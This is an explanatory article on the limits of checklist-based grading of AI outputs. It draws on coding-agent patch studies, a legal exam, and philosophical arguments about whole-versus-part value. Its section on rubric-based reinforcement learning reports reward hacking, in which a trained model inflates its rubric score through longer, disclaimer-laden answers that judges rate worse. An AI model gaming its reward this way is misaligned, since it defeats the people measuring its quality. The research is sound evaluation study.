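# Qualities of AI outputs that checklists of independent yes-or-no items fail to capture

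## How a checklist scores an answer and what that assumes

Checklist grading is a way to score an AI system's output, usually a long written answer from a large language model. The grader splits the question "is this good?" into many small yes-or-no questions, answers each one, and adds up the results. Most papers call the set of questions a rubric, a term from education for the written criteria a teacher uses to mark an essay.

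An answer can score well on its checklist and still seem poor to a careful reader because it contradicts itself, argues badly, makes the important point hard to find or leaves out something the reader needed. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that such qualities belong to an answer as a whole and are lost when a grader judges it in parts. Others blame badly written checklists. Still others reply that overall impressions are so unreliable that judging the parts is still the better method.

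### Items, weights and verdicts

A checklist is usually specific to one task. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world. The questions on the checklist, called items, include whether the answer names exactly five distinct artefacts, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the answer is clear and well organised. The judge who answers the items can be a person, but in most recent work it is another language model.

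Some items matter more than others, so each one is given a weight. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, an item can carry up to 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts items into four categories with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. An item can also describe a fault and carry a negative weight, so that an answer loses points for committing the fault. In *WHBench* (2026), which covers women's health, an answer gains 6 points for passing one of the safety items and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure. The designers chose these numbers to keep a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well.

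The usual way to turn the verdicts into one number is a weighted sum. Write $w_i$ for the weight of item $i$, and $s_i$ for the judge's verdict on it, which is 1 if the item is true of the answer and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator adds the weights of the items the answer meets and subtracts for its faults. The denominator is the most an answer could earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of checklist training in medicine and other fields, uses the same formula but counts a total below zero as zero.

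Scoring rules differ in ways that change an answer's score. Suppose a checklist has two desirable items worth 5 and 3 and one fault worth −2. An answer that meets only the 3-point item and avoids the fault scores 3/8, or 0.38. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer then gets 5/10, or 0.50, and a blank page gets 0.20 for avoiding the fault. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, score agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Their judge may abstain when the log of a run does not settle an item, and that item is then left out of the total. In one of their cases, the log supported all nine items, for a score of 9/9, but the file the agent had saved failed the benchmark's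 own test. They count such a failure as a tenth item, which lowered the score to 9/10.

### The score as a measurement and as a reward

The score can be used to compare models. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework for this kind of grading and uses it to score three "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write long reports. The test had 65 questions and 931 items, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 to 3. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's system scored 0.69, OpenAI's 0.62 and xAI's 0.58. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the order stayed the same, but the scores rose to 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62.

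The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce whatever scores highly, which may or may not be what the designers wanted.

For mathematics and code, the score can come from an answer key or a test program. Advice, essays and research reports have no such check. One older solution is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to predict which answers people will like. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models can pick up habits nobody fully understands, such as rewarding flattery. People can at least read a checklist. Lambert dates the spread of checklists as a training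 tool to late 2024 and 2025, and describes their items as "nearly-verifiable", a way to extend methods from mathematics and code to fields without clear right answers.

In the basic procedure described by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model reads a reference answer to each prompt and writes 7 to 20 checklist items from it. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the prompt, a judge model marks them against the items, and the scores become the rewards. They tested the result on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating, though in that version the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single rating instead of a sum of item scores. Using scores for training, rather than only for measurement, also risks reward hacking,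 in which a model learns to raise its score while moving away from what the score was supposed to measure.

### Atomic, analytic and overall grading

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three levels of detail in grading, adapted from educational assessment. Atomic grading reduces each criterion to a single yes-or-no statement, such as the *PanCanBench* item that the response should recommend that the user discuss the case with an oncologist. Analytic grading gives separate scores for broad dimensions, often on a scale. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with graded scales for helpfulness, naturalness, specificity and satisfaction, along with one yes-or-no item on factual accuracy. Overall grading, which many papers call holistic, gives one verdict on the entire output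 without adding up separate scores. The survey's example is MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark from 2023. An overall judgement can also be a pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers without scoring either.

Checklist scoring and overall grading overlap in practice. To check whether a museum proposal names five artefacts, a judge only has to count. Whether the proposal is clear and well organised is also a yes-or-no question, but to answer it the judge has to read the whole proposal and form an impression, much as in overall grading.

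### What "independent" means

Chen and colleagues define a rubric as having criteria that divide into "mutually independent units". The phrase covers at least three assumptions, and a checklist can satisfy one of them but violate another.

One assumption is that an author can write the items before seeing the answer. Qin and colleagues had a language model write 713 items for their 87 tasks from the instructions and the official tests alone, and they froze the lists before their judge read any runs. Freezing stops anyone from fitting the checklist to a particular run and makes scores comparable, but it also requires the author to foresee everything that could matter. If a model unexpectedly recommends a toxic herb in answer to a question about poor sleep, the score will not change unless the author included an item on unsafe remedies. Some researchers drop this assumption. *The Rules of the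 Game*, a survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, lists checklists that change during training as one of four main ways of building them.

Checklist scoring also assumes that a judge can decide each item without looking at the others. Gunjal and colleagues require every item to be self-contained for this reason, and *PanCanBench* uses full sentences where a phrase such as "discuss with oncologist" would be too vague. Rao and Callison-Burch send each item to the judge model in a separate call, so three judges and 14 items require 42 calls. They do this to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point influences the verdict on the next. The judge still sees the whole answer in each call, so an item can concern the answer as a whole. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asks item writers to include some items of this kind, such as whether earlier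 and later parts connect.

Adding up the points also assumes that each item contributes to quality by itself, whatever the verdicts on the rest. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) says that the weighted sum assumes criteria contribute "independently and linearly". Its counterexample is a patient who mentions a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so recommending it might earn credit with another patient but should lose points with this one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common patterns. Some items have a prerequisite. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong. Other items apply only under a condition. A penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty, for instance, makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. A checklist writer could write either kind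 of item in advance, and a judge could decide it correctly in isolation, but adding the points introduces the error.

Statisticians use "independent" in another sense, to mean that one verdict gives no information about another. Real criteria often aren't independent in this sense. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five supposedly distinct criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 over 210 attempts, which suggests two or three underlying factors. Correlation alone doesn't make a weighted sum wrong, since a capable system tends to get both its facts and its formatting right, and both are worth having. But it does change the effective weights, because two items of weight 1 that always get the same verdict act as one item of weight 2.

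### One critical item against ten minor ones

Suppose a man writes that he has had pressure in his chest for an hour and that his left arm aches. The checklist has one critical item, which is whether the answer tells him to call an ambulance now, and it has weight 5. Ten minor items, such as asking what medicines he takes, explaining what an electrocardiogram is and mentioning diet, have weight 1 each. The weights total 15.

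| | Critical item (weight 5) | Minor items (weight 1 each) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | met | 4 of 10 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Answer B | missed | 10 of 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Answer B scores higher, although a man who relies on it may stay at home during a heart attack. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it compensation when an answer makes up for a missed critical item by meeting several minor ones. If A had met one more minor item, the two answers would have tied at 10/15, and the score would not have shown that only A told the man to get help. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the same general problem in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, where they point out that quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

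An obvious remedy is to give the critical item a heavier weight. If its weight is $w$, A earns $w + 4$ points and B earns 10, so A scores higher once $w$ is above 6, but that threshold is specific to this pair. For an answer that only advises calling an ambulance to outscore one that meets every minor item but omits that advice, $w$ has to exceed the total weight of the minor items, which is 10 here and would be more on a longer list. Published weights often differ much less than that. On the scale of Gunjal and colleagues, four optional items are together worth 1.2, while one essential item is worth 1.0. Some researchers instead change the rule for combining verdicts, for instance by giving credit for a group of items only when the answer meets all of them.

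In training, how hard an item is to meet matters as well as its weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgent a case is with a reminder to drink water. If the two have equal weight, they bring equal reward, but the reminder is very easy for the model to produce.

### Four qualities that depend on more than one part

Much of the argument about checklists concerns global properties of an output, meaning those that depend on how its parts relate, what is missing, or what the reader needs.

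Coherence means that the parts of an output fit together. A travel plan is incoherent if it includes a hotel in Lyon on Tuesday night and a walking tour in Lisbon at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, even if the hotel and the tour are both excellent choices.

An argument is sound when its reasons are true and its conclusion follows from them. A business memo might correctly report that sales rose after a price cut and that the main competitor closed the same month, then conclude that the price cut caused the rise. That conclusion does not follow, because the competitor's closing could also explain the rise.

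An answer has appropriate emphasis when the position, length and force it gives each point match how much that point matters to the reader. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model's reply to a medical emergency advised calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other text.

An omission is harmful if it can hurt the reader. For example, instructions for replacing a light switch might get every wiring step right but leave out turning off the power.

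## Answers that passed the checklist and were judged poor

Researchers have found outputs in several fields that scored well on checklists but were judged poor overall, though the scores vary widely. In software, reviewers rejected patches that had passed every test. A model grading a Polish law exam gave three written judgments at least 85 points out of 100, but the examining committee gave none of them more than 37. The evidence from medicine and science is weaker because, although judges preferred the answers of a model with a lower checklist score, the higher-scoring model still missed most of the items.

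### Patches that pass every test

In software, automated tests serve as checklists. A programmer who fixes a bug usually writes tests along with the fix, and each one checks a yes-or-no fact about what the code does, such as whether a function returns an empty string when its input is empty. Benchmarks for coding agents reuse these tests. The agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and gets credit only if the patch passes every test. Passing some tests can't make up for failing others, as it could in a weighted sum, so there must be another explanation when a patch passes but is still poor.

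The maintainers of an open-source project make the overall judgement of whether to merge a change into the shared code. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with a reviewer's judgement on 18 real tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests and passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks. Four had passed all their tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood.

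| Problem the reviewers found | 11 patches that failed tests | 4 patches that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The human developer's 26 test cases covered ten kinds of input, and the agent's function behaved exactly like the human one. But the agent ignored a helper function already in the library and added unnecessary type checks. The patch also fell short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes. Its estimates for the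 four passing patches averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer had needed for a whole task.

METR's reviewers worked from a short checklist of their own, although METR calls the review holistic. They checked each patch for the five problems in the table and counted it as mergeable only if it had none. So the result doesn't show that good code has a quality that yes-or-no questions miss. The tests checked only behaviour, while the reviewers also used yes-or-no questions to assess documentation and readability. The sample is also small, with four passing patches from one model, and both projects have unusually high standards.

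METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger follow-up that used real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch proposed to a project.) Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 real problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. For the main analysis, the maintainers read only patches that had passed all the tests. They accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

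Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR used 68% as the models' full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' success rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, compared with 34.9 points before the correction. The gap appeared in all three projects, but it was much wider in pytest (43.1 points after correction) than in scikit-learn (18.3).

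METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting good patches over minor flaws. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainers had estimated that it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments stayed about as large. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

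They rejected some patches for being too wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the original problem, which are ordinary bugs that better tests might have caught. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

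The models may be capable of writing acceptable patches despite these results. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after the first review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that more recent ones might do better.

A maintainer's decision is an imperfect measure of quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes proposed by five coding agents and found that projects left some unmerged because of timing or workflow. That shouldn't affect METR's figures, since its maintainers reviewed patches outside the normal queue. Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered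 the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the patch's own tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the patch worked.

Some faults don't affect what a program does today, so tests of its present behaviour can't find them. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and they asked more than 20 maintainers to write down what they would require before merging a patch. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings will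 be separated from the rest. The maintainers had made this a "blocker", an item that reduces the whole score to zero when a patch fails it. A written item could again describe the fault, but only someone who knew the project thought to write it.

### Court judgments with near-full marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The judgment is worth 100 points. A candidate needs at least 50 to pass, and any "cardinal error" disqualifies the judgment whatever its score.

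Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models for the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model. The models could search statutes and earlier rulings, which human candidates could not. The official committee marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents and an answer key with twelve points of law and fact. The table gives GPT-4o's mark first and the committee's second, and leaves out one criterion worth 10 points.

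| Written by | Structure (of 20) | Legal provisions (of 30) | Factual analysis (of 30) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 / 18 | 28 / 0 | 27 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 88 / 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 / 10 | 28 / 0 | 27 / 8 | 8 / 7 | 90 / 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 15 / 1 | 28 / 0 | 25 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 85 / 8 |

GPT-4o and the committee disagreed mostly about the law and the facts, although they were also far apart on the structure of Bielik's judgment. They nearly agreed about the language of the two stronger judgments, and the committee marked the structure of GPT-4.1's judgment higher than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's marks for the three judgments were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's ranged over 29 points.

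The cardinal errors were basic. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding and ruled on claims that didn't exist. Claude reached a largely correct result but cited nonexistent articles of law and omitted the signatures, date and place from its judgment. GPT-4.1 wrote the most convincing imitation of a real ruling, but the committee found that it relied on irrelevant or misapplied case law and had "invented a problem not present in the case". All three mishandled the costs of the proceedings. The committee also objected to the number of judges on the panel, but Karp and colleagues contradict themselves about Claude's mistake. They write in one place that Claude named one judge when the case needed three, and in another that all the models named three when it needed one.

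At first glance, the judgments looked sound even to the committee. Its members found the faults only when they read more closely, so a quick overall judgment might have been as wrong as GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's judgment help explain the high marks. The case depended on some missing documents. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask the bidder for them, so the bidder should win. Bielik instead relied on Article 107(3), which concerns documents that a bidder may not add later. GPT-4o had the right criterion and the right answer, and it identified the error, but it underestimated how much the error mattered. It called the mistake a "minor discrepancy" and gave Bielik 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions, where the committee gave none.

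This is mainly a case of a judge misapplying a list that covered the law thoroughly. The list did lack the rule that a cardinal error disqualifies the whole judgment. Under that rule, all three would have failed even with the marks GPT-4o gave them. The case also differs quite a bit from ordinary checklist grading, because the eight criteria were broad point scales instead of yes-or-no items. GPT-4o had to consider the twelve points in the answer key, but it didn't give a verdict on each.

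The committee's marks are uncertain too. The exam's secrecy rules prevented a blind comparison, so its members knew that models had written the judgments, though they said this had not influenced them. Experienced graders of legal work also disagree with each other. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of legal grading, reports on a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, or about 36% of the scale. The smallest gap between GPT-4o and the Polish committee was 51 points out of 100. The exams aren't directly comparable, but ordinary disagreement between graders seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

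### Higher scores for answers that judges liked less

Training on checklist scores can also lead to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge may give credit for items the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the items correctly when the checklist leaves out something important.

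They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own checklist. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the model's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

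#### When the judge misapplies the items

To find the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the items for which the judge had just begun to give credit. They calculated what share of that new credit, by weight, all three panel members would have refused. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The score the model was trained on kept rising, while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the share was between 15% and 28% and didn't grow over time.

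There were 53,447 of these mistakes across all the runs, and they fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Sometimes an item asked for several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that had only some of them, such as one that mentioned three examples but didn't explain each one as the item required. Sometimes the judge gave credit for a statement that the answer only implied. And sometimes it accepted a claim on the right topic that wasn't the claim in the item. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was almost the same for both.

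In a separate test on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations, the weak judge's mistakes hurt the medical model trained with it. That model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

#### When the checklist leaves things out

A better judge therefore solved much of the first problem, but a second one remained. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and the model trained under the strong judge. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. By majority vote and excluding ties, the trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 of 432 prompts, while the reverse happened on 8.

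The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell by far the most, as the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. In another study of training on clinical tasks, coverage also rose while appropriateness fell.

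The checklists gave the model an incentive to write more. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 12,956 items for these prompts by what the judge had to check. Items that rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact, a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that rewarded the absence of a fault, such as a medical error or made-up eligibility criteria, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. The weights may have been so uneven because it's easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading.

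During training, the weighted share of presence items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These items are among the easiest to meet because a model can add much the same sentence to every answer.

The researchers then compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the presence items tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). However, the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence items met (−0.01). This suggests that these answers contained more errors because they made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable.

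Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their analysis is correlational. They show that presence scores, length and false claims rose together, but not that the uneven weights caused the decline in quality. To test that, someone would have to train models on reweighted checklists, or on ones with more penalties for errors, and compare the results.

The HealthBench comparison gives the explanation some support. Presence items carry 76.1% of the weight there and absence items 22.5%, and the two kinds of judging conflicted less. The trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's. Excluding ties again, the trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% before. But the HealthBench prompts were different and the model had not trained on those checklists, so the smaller conflict may have other causes. The science run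 with the strong judge also came closer to parity, although the trained model still won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons with the original.

Models made all the overall judgements, which is a serious limitation. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied individual items, but no clinician compared the two sets of answers and gave an overall verdict. The panel's instructions may also have widened the gap, because they gave firm guidance on the faults that training had made worse. The judges had no checklist for the particular prompt, but they were told to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score, and to pay special attention to factual errors. They were also told to score an answer with many points, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one.

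The trained model's checklist score was also low. Its answers met items worth 42.7% of the total weight, up from 29.2% before training. The experiment shows that a model's score can rise while these judges rate its answers worse, but not how they would rate an answer that met nearly all the items, including the few that forbid false statements.

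## The view that some qualities belong only to the whole

Many of the faults in these cases could have become checklist items once somebody found them. Some writers on assessment think those items would not have been enough, because no list of parts can capture certain qualities of the whole. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* quotes Hamp-Lyons, a specialist in writing assessment, who wrote in 1990 that a text has qualities "greater than the sum of the text's countable elements", and that only carefully chosen and trained readers can recognise them.

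### Sadler's case against preset criteria

The most detailed argument for this view comes from university teaching. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, compared analytic grading, which uses a published list of criteria, with holistic grading for essays, designs, clinical consultations and other student work that has no single correct answer. His criteria are broad qualities with several levels, such as coherence or originality, rather than yes-or-no items, but the scores are again usually combined in a weighted sum. He claims that the two methods would give many works different grades even if graders applied both correctly.

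Sadler starts from a mismatch that experienced teachers notice between their overall judgement of an essay and its scores on separate criteria. A teacher may think an essay is brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, which the formula requires for the top grade. Another essay may do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. Sadler writes that teachers generally trust their overall judgement more, and that many adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they believe in. They rarely mention this to students or colleagues, because it looks like fudging.

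One cause of the mismatch is that criteria that look distinct on paper tend to overlap when a teacher applies them. A teacher who has already scored an essay's "structure" and "clarity", for example, may find nothing left to assess under "coherence". Two teachers can also agree on an essay's grade while disagreeing substantially about its scores on the separate criteria.

Another cause is that some criteria come to mind only when a teacher reads a particular work. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once gathered more than 50 from such lists and thought there were others. Any usable list is therefore a sample, and some essays will have an important feature that it doesn't cover. The teacher can't always name that feature. Even when the teacher can, counting it breaks an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria matter, and ignoring it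 produces a grade the teacher thinks is wrong.

The obvious remedy is a longer list. Sadler doubts that it would work, because criteria interact. A confident tone may improve a report, and so may a frank account of the gaps in its data, but a report with both can read as if its author had not understood the gaps. For two yes-or-no items, an interaction adds a third term to the weighted sum:

$$Q = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_{12} s_1 s_2$$

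The last term matters only when the answer meets both items, and in the report example $w_{12}$ is negative. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, any of which could need its own term. Sadler argues more generally that when someone divides a work into components, whatever held them together has to be put back, and that finer divisions make this harder. He describes student work that is polished, technically sophisticated and complete in all its essential elements, but doesn't work as a whole. He also thinks some criteria are tacit, meaning people learn them through experience and can't express them in words.

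Under Sadler's test, a list of criteria fails if somebody can find or invent an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but isn't good. One clear example shows that a particular list is incomplete, but not that every possible list would be. Somebody who can name a missing criterion, or who notices an interaction between criteria, can add an item for it. Only the tacit criteria couldn't be added this way, and Sadler gives no worked example of one.

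Sadler's evidence is also informal. He developed his observations in conversations with academics and did not count how often the two kinds of grade differ. He acknowledges that formulas have matched or beaten expert judges in some fields, but replies that researchers could test those formulas against an outside fact, such as the result of a medical scan, while an essay's grade has no such check. Holistic grades lack that check too, and Sadler admits that his criticisms don't by themselves establish a case for holistic grading. He calls the overall judgement "truer" because it can take more into account, which shows that it could be more accurate but not that it usually is.

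His argument also excludes tasks in which a few measurements fully capture quality, such as designing a problem-solving method that matters only for whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Some AI outputs are like this, and others are much more like essays.

### Moore's organic unities

A century earlier, the British philosopher G. E. Moore had warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he called a whole "organic" when the two differ.

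Moore's main example is a person who is conscious of a beautiful object. He thought the object had little or no value if nobody was aware of it. Consciousness alone doesn't add much either, since being conscious of something dull may be worth nothing. Yet he thought awareness of beauty was very valuable, worth far more than the two parts added together. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) gives an example closer to criticism, an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful.

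Moore didn't conclude that nobody could calculate the value of such a whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* explains, he only added a term. If two parts are worth $a$ and $b$ on their own, the whole they form is worth

$$a + b + c$$

where $c$ is the value of the whole "as a whole" and can be positive or negative. The parts keep their own values wherever they occur. F. H. Bradley and other Idealist philosophers held the stronger view that the parts' values dissolve in the whole, so nobody can compute its value from them. The encyclopedia also describes an alternative in which a part's value changes with its surroundings, so that $a$ becomes $a + c$. The total is the same either way.

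Both versions have counterparts in checklist scoring. A checklist writer can add an item for the relation between two parts, which corresponds to Moore's $c$, or make the weight of one item depend on the verdict on another, so that recommending amoxicillin earns credit only if the patient has no penicillin allergy. Moore's principle is therefore a reason not to assume that a simple sum is always right, but it is not an objection to scoring by parts in general. Someone still has to recognise the relation and decide how much it matters.

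The principle also fits some kinds of writing better than others. Moore was concerned with things that are good in themselves, and he treated value as a means separately. A poem may be good in itself, but medical advice is good mainly because of what happens to the patient. If a reply omits a warning and the patient is harmed, the harm explains why the reply was bad, and there is no need to appeal to organic unity. Heathwood reports a similar objection to some of the philosophical examples: a varied life may seem better than a monotonous one with equally good days only because monotony causes boredom. Philosophers also dispute the principle itself, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* argues against relying on it.

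### Sibley on what a description can't settle

Moore's formula leaves open how anyone would know that a whole has the extra value. The philosopher Frank Sibley's argument in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) bears on this question. Sibley used "aesthetic terms" to mean words that take some taste or perceptiveness to apply, such as "delicate", "balanced", "unified" and "tightly-knit". Anyone with normal senses and intelligence can notice non-aesthetic features, such as a pale colour or a regular rhyme. He agreed that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its non-aesthetic features, but claimed that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees an aesthetic quality.

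A vase described as pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled may well be delicate, but it could also be insipid. A listener couldn't tell which from a longer description of the same kind, and would have to see the vase.

Sibley compares aesthetic terms with two other kinds of concept. A figure is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, because nobody can list everything that counts. But skill at chess or in handling evidence can only count in favour of intelligence, and someone with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. Aesthetic terms don't work even in this looser way, because a feature such as regular metre can give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

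Sibley did allow that a description can rule out a quality. For example, a painting with only a few pale blue and grey bars can't be garish. By analogy, a checklist might show that an essay isn't unified, perhaps because its sections address different questions, even if no checklist could guarantee unity.

Sibley also imagines a man without taste who studies many examples and works out rules from them. The man would often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object could make his rules give the wrong answer. According to Sibley, he would be guessing that things are delicate without seeing that they are. Guesses that are usually right may be good enough for ranking essays, but they are riskier as a training reward because they leave room for reward hacking.

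The argument covers only some of the qualities that matter in prose and advice. "Unified" and "balanced" are Sibley's examples, so it plausibly applies to style, some kinds of coherence and perhaps emphasis. It gives little reason to think logic works the same way, since whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on taste. Checking whether instructions for replacing a light switch mention turning off the power doesn't take taste either, although it may take expertise to realise that they should.

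Sibley's argument also doesn't rule out putting the global quality on the checklist. A judge who answers "Is this essay unified?" with yes or no has to read the essay and use the perceptiveness that Sibley describes. He argues against replacing that question with smaller ones that don't require this ability. Sadler does object to broad items, because if a list includes "overall assessment" among its criteria, the total counts some qualities twice.

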